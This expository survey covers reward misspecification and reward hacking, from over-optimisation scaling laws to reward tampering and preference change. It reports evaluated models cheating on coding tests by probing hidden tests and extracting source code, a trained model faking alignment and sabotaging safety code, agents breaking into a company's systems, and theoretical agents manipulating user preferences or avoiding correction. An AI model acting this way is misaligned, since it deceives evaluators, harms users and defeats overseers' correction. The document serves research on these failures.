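Here α describes the initial benefit of optimisation, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors lower the gold score as optimisation continues. Both depend on the method and the reward model. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per question, and falls back to zero when d is 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed it with up to 60,000, which is better evidence than fitting a formula after seeing all the results.

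Random errors explain only part of this. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for noise, and on average only half of the apparent improvement is real. But the gold score would still rise as selection became stronger. For it to fall, the proxy must be wrong in a more systematic way, for example about kinds of answers that were rare in its training data.

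Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

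More recent work asks how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain in true reward is at most

σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the spread of true rewards among answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. The logarithm comes from a familiar fact about selection, that the best of N independent normal draws exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 log N). M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so they can't support a better selection than that.

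With σ at 1 and p at 0.01, the gain is at most about 3.3 with 10,000 comparisons and about 4.5 with a million, so a hundred times as much data raises the maximum gain by a little over a third. The useful KL budget rises from 5.3 to 9.9. Exceeding it brings no further guaranteed benefit and risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, and report that it explains 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. Oddly, though, the simplified model treats the rewards of different answers as independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third, even though a reward model is meant to generalise. The ceiling also doesn't predict how far performance falls when someone optimises too hard. In all of these experiments, a model stands in for the people whose preferences matter.

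### Correcting one error at a time

Penalising length to correct a reward model that overvalues long answers can cause other problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward in proportion to the length of each answer. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty was responsible for both changes.

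The reward model had presumably given confident answers higher scores all along, and the penalty made confidence a relatively better way to earn a high score. A designer who checked only the length of the answers would have called the repair a success. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a real repair from one that shifts the problem elsewhere, because the trained model produces different answers from those in the set. They examined 30 published works on such repairs and found none with the evidence needed to show that the repair had worked. They propose training or selecting against the repaired reward, then measuring both the feature that the repair targets and several others.

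### Means treated as ends

Some errors in a proxy look harmless because they reward something useful. The thirst penalty in Hungry-Thirsty was one such error, and it helped agents learn. But *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small reward for the means can make an agent abandon the end.

The example has three states. In the first, the agent waits for an opportunity, which arrives with a small probability at each step. The opportunity takes it to an intermediate state, where each step gives a reward of -1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward and sends it back to waiting. Suppose the opportunity has a 1% chance of arriving at each step and the goal gives a reward of 100. An agent that always moves on completes a cycle in 102 steps on average and collects a total reward of 99, or about 0.97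 per step.

Now suppose the proxy mixes 97% of the true reward with 3% of each state's value:

| State | True reward | Value relative to waiting | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| Goal | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

The intermediate state has a high value because the goal is one step away. Under the proxy, staying in that state earns 1.9 per step, while moving on earns only about 1 because the agent spends most of its time waiting. The best policy under the proxy is therefore to stay there forever, which earns −1 per step under the true reward, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing, however small, has this effect if the goal's reward is large enough and the opportunity is rare enough.

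A shaping potential avoids this problem because the agent gains nothing by waiting in a promising state, whereas the mixed proxy rewards the agent again for every step it stays there.

A reward function learned from people's preferences can depart from what they intended. When someone compares two short clips of an agent's behaviour, they may prefer the one that ends in a promising position. Standard reward learning assumes that they judge only the rewards within the clip, so it treats the position as rewarding in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people judge single-step clips this way, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, it is a mixture of reward and value.

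Marklund and colleagues also point to an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. A reward model trained on human feedback gave the agent credit for reaching the top rung, and it stayed there indefinitely. This supports the mechanism, but the theorem covers only the three-state example. The mechanism needs a high-reward goal that the agent can't revisit often and a promising state where it can linger, and they leave open how common such environments are. They also expect real reward models to mix reward and value less neatly than their definition requires.

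### Reading the written reward as evidence

All these failures come from an agent that takes its reward literally. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that the agent should instead treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. The designer chose it with certain environments in mind, and presumably because it led to good behaviour there. The agent therefore assumes that

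P(proxy | intended) ∝ exp( β J(π) )

where π is the policy that the proxy produces in the designer's environments, J(π) is that policy's return under the intended reward, and β says how good the designer is at choosing proxies. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible intended reward.

For example, suppose a designer gives a robot a reward of 10 for reaching a target and −1 for each step, and none of the designer's maps contain lava. On a new map, a four-step route crosses one square of lava and an eight-step route avoids it. A robot that takes the reward literally crosses the lava, because that route earns 10 − 4 = 6 and the other earns 10 − 8 = 2. But the reward would have worked equally well on the old maps whatever the designer thought of lava, so it is no evidence about lava and reading it doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava.

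The robot can be uncertain about the reward and still cross the lava. If it assigns equal probability to a square of lava being worth −20, 0 or 20, the average is 0 and the short route still has the higher expected reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their agents avoid risk, for instance by judging each route by its worst plausible reward. The short route then scores −14, and the robot takes the long one.

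The method works only if the robot can tell that lava is something new. If its sensors can't distinguish lava from red soil, it has no reason to be cautious. A very cautious robot may avoid too much, because nearly every real environment contains things the designer didn't consider, and most of them are harmless. Like the machine in an assistance game, the robot also depends on its designer's assumptions about which rewards are plausible.

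A more serious limit is that inverse reward design assumes the reward worked well in the environment it was written for. OpenAI's boat failed in the same game its reward was chosen for. An agent using inverse reward design would have seen that the score led to circling and taken this as evidence that the designers wanted circling. The method is therefore better suited to rewards that worked in testing and were then used in a new situation than to rewards that were wrong from the beginning.

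### Cheating in current models

Language models that write software also find ways to score well without doing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

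METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

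The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts. Counting them as failures, its standard practice, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because the exclusion removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

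The same submissions thus give results that differ by a factor of more than 20, depending on whether they are scored on passing the tests or on doing the task properly. METR evaluated a finished model and didn't study its training, so the result doesn't show where the habit came from. METR also notes that its own prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

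METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see. It would worry more if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Penalising only the cheating that a monitor catches creates another proxy for what the developer intended.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) examines what happens when a model learns to cheat during training. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending the test program early with the code that signals success. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in real coding environments that they knew to be vulnerable. The model learned to cheat, which was unsurprising given the setup.

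The researchers hadn't trained the behaviour that came with it. When they asked the model about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. When they had it work on the code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but the misbehaviour persisted when it acted as an agent. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) likewise warns that common interventions can hide this kind of misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it.

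The most informative result came when the prompt during training said that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The reward and the cheating it rewarded were the same with or without that instruction, so knowing the reward function isn't enough to predict what a model will learn from it. Because the researchers chose vulnerable environments and told the model about the tricks, the study can't show how often such cheating and misbehaviour arise in normal training.

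### Whether trained agents pursue reward

That is the gap between the proxy reward and what the agent pursues. It is easy to overlook, because textbooks say that an agent maximises reward, and this sounds like a description of what the agent wants. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an influential essay in AI alignment, argues that agents trained by reinforcement learning will probably not care mainly about reward. (Turner later added that the essay is about policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment.)

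Turner starts from what reward does in the algorithm, which is to make some actions more likely in some situations. In the essay's phrase, "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Suppose a person rewards a robot whenever it puts trash in a bin. At those moments, the robot's network is responding to trash and bins, and training strengthens those responses. Training doesn't automatically add thoughts about reward, and it can't strengthen such thoughts if the robot has never acted on them.

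Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but it may not produce agents that want reward, though one reply holds that it should. Training also selects for whatever goes along with getting reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object in training, an agent that seeks red objects gets just as much reward as one that seeks reward. Turner points out that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that care mainly about it.

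The convergence theorems imply that an agent would travel across the world for a very rewarding drug, but only after it had tried everything, including the drug. No agent in the real world explores like that, and one that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so the theorems don't establish that a real agent would make the trip.

Critics of the essay replied that what is rewarded always differs somewhere from the intended task. Where it does, an agent that does whatever scores well earns more reward than one that simply does the task, so further training should favour it. Turner's argument about the robot is a partial answer, since training can only strengthen what an agent sometimes does. But that answer applies better to a robot that starts with no knowledge than to a language model, which has been trained on text about rewards, tests and graders before reinforcement learning begins.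 Turner acknowledged in 2022 not having analysed this case.

People are also weaker evidence than the essay suggests. Most people don't devote their lives to stimulating their reward systems, but that may be because human brains do much more than learn from reward. And some algorithms do search for reward. An agent that predicts the reward of each plan and picks the plan with the highest prediction is pursuing predicted reward.

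Turner is right that reward is not by definition an agent's goal. But his essay's practical advice to stop worrying about finding objectives that are safe to maximise doesn't follow, because a flawed proxy can do damage simply by strengthening the wrong behaviour. The boat circled without wanting points, and the language models in the over-optimisation experiments got worse by the gold score whether or not they had any notion of reward.

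### Goals that generalise wrongly

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward function, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In a new situation, the agent still acts competently but pursues something its designers didn't intend. In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end.

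The reward in CoinRun was correct, so nobody could have found the fault by examining it. To see why training doesn't reveal the problem, consider a maze in which the exit is red and reaching it earns a reward. Three agents behave identically there:

| What the agent pursues | In training | If the exit is grey and a red object lies elsewhere | If the reward comes from a button instead |
|---|---|---|---|
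| The exit | goes to the exit | goes to the exit | goes to the exit |
| Red objects | goes to the exit | goes to the red object | goes to the exit |
| Reward | goes to the exit | goes to the exit | presses the button |

(The last row assumes that the agent knows where its reward comes from.) An observer in inverse reinforcement learning faces the same ambiguity, but here the learning algorithm resolves it, and the designer may not find out how until conditions change. Moving the red object during training would rule out the second agent. More varied training generally helps, but only with the features that the designer thinks to vary.

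### Models that reason about their graders

An agent that pursues reward is harder to rule out, because it does whatever the designer rewards in every training environment. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a December 2025 post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compares three predictions about powerful AI systems. They might pursue reward itself, follow a collection of habits that each apply in certain contexts, or have an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Each can produce behaviour that earns a high reward, so a high reward alone isn't evidence for one over the others.

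Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from January 2026, argues that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because reward is a simple goal and pursuing it leads to rewarded behaviour without unnecessary reasoning. An agent with an unrelated long-term goal would first have to work out that getting a high reward now would help it later. But the same argument applies to several closely related goals, so it doesn't favour reward over them.

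Current models do at least think about how people will test them. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about its evaluation environment. In August 2026, METR also reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation seemed to be driven mainly by an interest in how the evaluation's scorer worked. Such models aren't comparable to the trash robot, which had no thoughts about its reward for training to strengthen.

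A model can think about a grader without wanting a high score for its own sake. A model that writes "this should get a high score" may only mean that the answer is good, may be imitating what it has read about AI systems, or may want the score as a step towards something else. Many programming tasks also have hidden tests, so a model can get into the habit of looking for them. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. METR's evaluation measured ability and wasn't designed to offer that choice.

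*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that models with different motives can behave almost identically in training but lead to radically different outcomes once in use. For example, a model that passes tests out of habit may still do ordinary work well when there are no tests, while one that wants a high score may stop trying when it believes that nobody is grading. The post adds that an AI system may also reflect on its own motives and change them, an important influence that the behavioural selection model leaves out.

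## How rewards and the preferences behind them change

In all the failures described so far, the intended reward stayed the same and the agent departed from it. But what people want can change too, and so can the connection between what they want and the reward signal. Suppose a fitness assistant receives a reward of 1 for every 1,000 steps its user walks. There are four ways this reward can drift away from what it was meant to capture:

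- The world changes. The user starts cycling to work, and steps no longer measure how much exercise they get.
- The user's preferences change by themselves. After having a child, the user cares more about sleep than about fitness.
- The agent changes the user's preferences. It praises high step counts every evening until the user cares more about the count than about being healthy.
- The agent changes the process that produces the signal. It writes extra steps into the tracker's log.

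In the first two cases, the designer should update the reward function. In the last two, the agent gains because its actions can affect the preferences or the signal. This creates a conflict, because the agent might also influence any channel for updating the reward.

### How much preferences shift

Training methods for language models mostly ignore all four cases. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025), which proposes a method for long conversations, notes that standard preference training typically assumes a static reward. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues tested this assumption in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025). They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, describing each patient by eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session to check whether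 people gave the same answer again.

The 404 people who completed at least three sessions, over a period of up to two weeks, chose against their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often on harder pairs, where more features favoured each side. For comparison, someone who answered the same pair six times by tossing a coin would choose against their more common answer about 34% of the time.

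Simple models trained on people's choices made more errors for participants with unstable answers, and these errors grew over time. Some participants seemed to rely on fewer features in later sessions, while others seemed to vary at random. Those who relied on fewer features may have worked out what matters, or they may have been tired. A designer should follow the change if they had worked out what matters and ignore it if they were tired, but it's impossible to tell which from the choices alone. Two weeks is also a short time for moral views to change, so much of the instability may be noise.

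### Why the Bellman equation gives no guidance

The Bellman equation uses the same reward function R for the next step and for every step after it. If a person's preferences change between two steps, the equation doesn't determine which preferences to use when scoring the later step.

One apparent solution is to add the current preference to the state. Let θ (theta) stand for the person's current preference and R_θ for the reward function that represents it. Then

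V∗(s,θ) = maxₐ Σ P(s′,θ′|s,θ,a) ( R_θ(s,a,s′) + γ V∗(s′,θ′) )

where the sum covers every combination of next state s′ and next preference θ′. The equation holds again, and value iteration converges as before. But θ′ is now one of the things that the agent's action affects. The maximum therefore favours actions that lead to preferences that are easy to satisfy, just as it favours actions that lead to good states.

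For example, suppose an agent can either leave a person's preference alone or alter it. The two outcomes have these values:

| Policy | Value by the original preference | Value by the altered preference |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the preference alone | 5 | 3 |
| Alter it | 2 | 9 |

Which policy is better depends on which preference is used to score them. Leaving the preference alone scores 5 under the original preference and 3 under the altered one, while altering it scores 2 under the original and 9 under the altered one. An agent that scores each outcome by the preference the person has at the time compares 5 with 9, so it alters the preference. The person ends up more satisfied, but with an outcome they would originally have rejected.

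Comparing 5 with 9 also assumes that the two preferences use the same scale. Dividing the altered preference's values by 3 turns them into 1 and 3 and keeps the two outcomes in the same order, but the agent now compares 5 with 3 and leaves the preference alone. The person's choices can't be used to tell which scale is right, because they are the same on both. Someone has to decide how to compare satisfaction before and after the change, much as they would when comparing two different people.

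### Decision processes with changing rewards

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this problem as a modified Markov decision process. They replace the single reward function with a family of functions R_θ, where θ covers anything in a person's mind that affects how they judge an action, including beliefs and moods. The transition function gives the joint probability of the next state and the next θ. They deliberately leave open which R_θ should score which step, so the designer has to choose a rule for scoring whole histories. Once that rule is chosen, an ordinary Markov decision process can represent the problem, though its state may need to include the history.

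In one example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob values the system doing nothing at 10 per step and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Showing him one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values seeing more at 100 and the system doing nothing at −100. If the system then does nothing, his original preferences return.

Suppose the system maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment. Over two steps, always showing him conspiracies earns −100 + 100 = 0, and never showing them earns 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, so the system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible preferences and a permanent change from one to the other. If the change makes a higher average reward possible in the long run, an agent that plans far enough ahead will cause it,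 because the lasting gain eventually outweighs any initial loss.

Planning less far ahead doesn't always help. Clickbait, for example, gets more engagement immediately but makes users trust the recommendations less. A system that considers only the next step will always choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead can learn to avoid it.

Another example uses the same numbers for a digital personal trainer. Diana is tired and doesn't want the trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and wants more, even at times when she is tired. Many people would approve of the trainer's influence and disapprove of the recommender's, but the two decision processes are mathematically identical, so no rule based only on the numbers can treat them differently. A fuller model could include other relevant facts, such as whether the agent misled the person. Carroll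 and colleagues accept that this might settle some cases, but they doubt that designers could include everything relevant in practice.

They compare eight objectives. The table applies each of them to the choice between leaving a preference alone and altering it, assuming that the preference would not have changed by itself:

| Objective | Which preference scores the outcome | Choice in the example | Main weakness |
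|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the one held at each step | alter | favours making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | the one held at the end | alter | ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | the one held at the start | leave alone | can lock people into old preferences |
| Natural shifts | those the person would have had without the agent | leave alone | can't improve on how the person would have developed |
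| Constrained real-time reward | the one held at each step, with no influence allowed | leave alone | may allow the agent to do very little |
| Myopic reward | the current one, looking one step ahead | depends on how soon altering pays | limits the agent and still allows clickbait |
| Privileged reward | one that the designer selects | depends on the selection | someone has to justify the selection |
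| ParetoUD | all of them, and none may rate the result below inaction | leave alone | may allow only inaction |

Under simplifying assumptions, existing systems resemble several of these. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time resemble real-time reward. Training a language model on human comparisons resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after it has affected them. Training can therefore reward answers that flatter or persuade them.

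An agent scored by initial reward gains nothing from changing the standard by which it is scored, which makes this objective look like the safest choice. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers learn his preferences, the highest-scoring policy is to keep him that way. Retraining on his latest preferences may not help, because he will say he wants more conspiracy theories.

The agent may also change a person's preferences as a side effect of satisfying the initial ones. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but will come to hate it if he becomes one. An agent that serves his initial preference will encourage him to start writing and to keep writing, even when he rates his life at −10 per step.

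ParetoUD is one of Carroll and colleagues' own proposals. It allows a policy only if the policy is at least as good as inaction by the standard of every preference the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved by one preference's standard without getting worse by another's. This avoids choosing between preferences, but it means that any one of them can rule out a policy, so a preference that could result only from manipulation can block a plan that involves no manipulation.

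Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers will have to either build very cautious systems or make difficult judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. Their small examples show that each objective can fail, but do not show how often it would fail with real users. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even though they have no general theory of how to do it.

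### Learning a reward while pursuing it

An agent that pursues a reward function while still learning it can also influence which one it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies such agents. It defines a learning process as a rule that gives the probability of each reward function after any complete history of actions and observations.

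In one example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a reward function. It is easier to do well as a banker, so the banker reward gives 10 and the doctor reward gives 1. Whether the child can affect what it learns depends on what the parents would say.

Suppose the parents agree on a career, but the child doesn't know which one. Asking either parent then reveals a fact that was already settled. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process like this uninfluenceable, because the environment determines the reward function and the agent's actions only provide information about it.

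If the child knows that the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable. A process is unriggable if the agent's policy does not affect the expected reward function, which is the average of the possible reward functions weighted by their probabilities.

A process can also be unriggable but still influenceable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child can't change the odds by choosing whom to ask, so the process is unriggable. But if the parents disagree, the answer depends on which one the child asks, so there was no settled fact to discover and the process is influenceable.

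Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, one can construct, for any unriggable process, an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history. Both processes lead to the same optimal behaviour, which may still be bad because the construction also reproduces any flaws in the original.

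In one chess example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards but not the sides. The chance that it is assigned the reward for a white win is one half whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning, so swapping is the best policy.

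Rigging can be worse still. Suppose the mother would say banker, the father would say doctor, and asking the mother costs 1 under either reward function:

| Action | Result by the banker reward | Result by the doctor reward | Reward function learned | Reward the agent counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better by both reward functions, but the agent compares 9 with 1 and asks the mother. It accepts a guaranteed loss by every candidate reward function to learn the one that is easier to satisfy. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a loss. For every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes the agent accept one.

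They also trained Q-learning agents on a small grid with money, a stethoscope and the two parents. In one version, both parents would answer "doctor" if asked. An agent that hadn't asked weighted the two reward functions equally, so it expected 4.9 from going straight to the money. It never asked, because the answer would have left it with only the doctor reward. Under that reward, going to the money scored −0.1, while going straight to the stethoscope would have scored 0.9.

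One way to keep an agent from manipulating its own reward function is to base that function on what would have happened if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. For example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can write in the envelope itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it is told instead to maximise the reward someone would have written if nobody had switched it on. This method requires the agent to predict correctly what would have happened under the default policy, and it ignores anything people learn only because the agent is running.

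### Tampering with the reward process

The same problem arises with the system that computes the reward. The "write" action added earlier to the two-state world was an example, since it set the next reward without doing anything useful. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two forms of reward tampering. The agent can change the reward function itself, including by interfering with the feedback that trains it, or change the function's inputs.

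Rats in a well-known experiment from the 1950s did something like tampering with their own reward when they pressed a lever to stimulate an electrode in the brain, even forgetting to eat. A self-driving car would tamper with the input to its reward function if it exploited a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination. OpenAI's boat did neither, since it left its scoring system intact.

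Everitt and colleagues illustrate the first form with a grid of rocks and diamonds. The user wants the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, but the reward function mistakenly gives more reward for rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two squares that change its rewards for rocks and diamonds. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent gets the most reward by making both rewards positive and collecting everything.

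One way to remove an agent's direct incentive to change its reward function is to have it judge plans by the function it has now. Let Θₜ be the reward function in place at step t. At step k, an ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future steps, so it can gain by changing Θₜ. The modified agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead. It uses Θₖ to score even plans that would change the reward function, so the change earns nothing directly.

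This agent may still resist correction. If it takes into account that a corrected version of itself would stop collecting rocks, it avoids the user and preserves the mistake. A variant plans as if its current reward function would control all its later actions. The variant has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction on its way and collects diamonds. But it also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidental damage, so designers have to decide whether accepting correction or preventing such damage matters more.

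These results depend on the assumption, among others, that changing the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This is plausible for a number in a computer's memory but not for a person's preferences, which affect what the person does. An agent rewarded when a user buys something may therefore gain by changing the user's tastes, even if it judges the purchase by its current reward function.

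Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that learn about a fixed reward function from the user's feedback, as in an assistance game. Such an agent has no reason to make the feedback less accurate, but it may have a reason to get more feedback and might interrogate the user against their will. It could also ignore valid corrections if it makes a mistaken assumption about how feedback relates to what the user wants.

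One proposal for preventing input tampering is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its sensors. An agent that puts a picture of a diamond in front of its camera still believes there is no diamond there, so it gains nothing. This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the observations contain enough information to show whether the task is done.

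These remedies all address the agent's reasons to tamper, but none of them supplies a good reward function. A designer also has to specify which changes count as tampering, because a Markov decision process represents both a user's correction and an agent's sabotage as transitions from one reward function to another.

### Whether to keep updating

Spizzirri argues that specifying values goes wrong when the specification stops updating from the process it governs. He calls this closure. For example, he imagines a system whose designers value transparency and take it to mean giving clear explanations. Later the system becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that don't match how it actually reached its answers. The old specification doesn't distinguish these from accurate explanations, because nobody needed the distinction when it was written.

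He considers retraining insufficient because the system still optimises a fixed target between rounds. He distinguishes four things that can be closed: the model's weights, its objective, human oversight, and the concepts it uses to interpret values. A system counts as closed if its objective and concepts are fixed, even if its weights keep changing. He wants systems to develop values through continuing interaction with people and with the consequences of their own actions.

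A fixed reward goes out of date when the world or people's preferences change, as a fitness assistant's does when its user takes up cycling. Developers can check for this by collecting new judgements and comparing them with the old reward model's scores. The comparison won't prove that the new judgements are right, but it can show that the old scores no longer match them. It therefore goes too far to claim that observing a closed specification can never reveal whether it still tracks what people value.

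Retraining also helps with a different problem, over-optimisation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports simulations in which repeated rounds of training a reward model reduced it, with the gains levelling off after three rounds. Each round brought the reward model closer to a fixed "gold" model used as the standard, so the result doesn't show how often developers should retrain when people's preferences are changing.

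When preferences change, newer data isn't automatically better. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of how language models can keep learning, says the main difficulty is then conflict between old and new preferences, rather than the model forgetting what it learned earlier. Developers have to decide how much weight to give recent feedback and whether it can override safety rules.

The stronger objection to Spizzirri is that an agent can steer a specification that keeps updating. Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Spizzirri concedes that the development of values might be manipulated, but thinks the risk is manageable because people can observe the process and intervene, as they do with children. The comparison is weak where the agent influences the observers, as when Bob reports that everything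 is going well after the recommender has changed him.

An uninfluenceable process avoids this by letting the agent keep learning about a target it can't change. Spizzirri would still call the process closed because the target is fixed in advance. A person whose values really change may also have no single fixed target to learn. Designers would then need a rule for which changes the agent should follow, such as only those that happen without its involvement. That rule would exclude changes the agent causes by teaching as well as those it causes by manipulation.

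Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent learns from feedback in an uninfluenceable way, but users can replace the learning process if it causes problems. The agent plans as if they never will, so it has no reason to prevent the replacement or bring it about. This protects users' ability to correct the agent but not their judgement, and a user whose preferences the agent has already changed may see nothing to correct.
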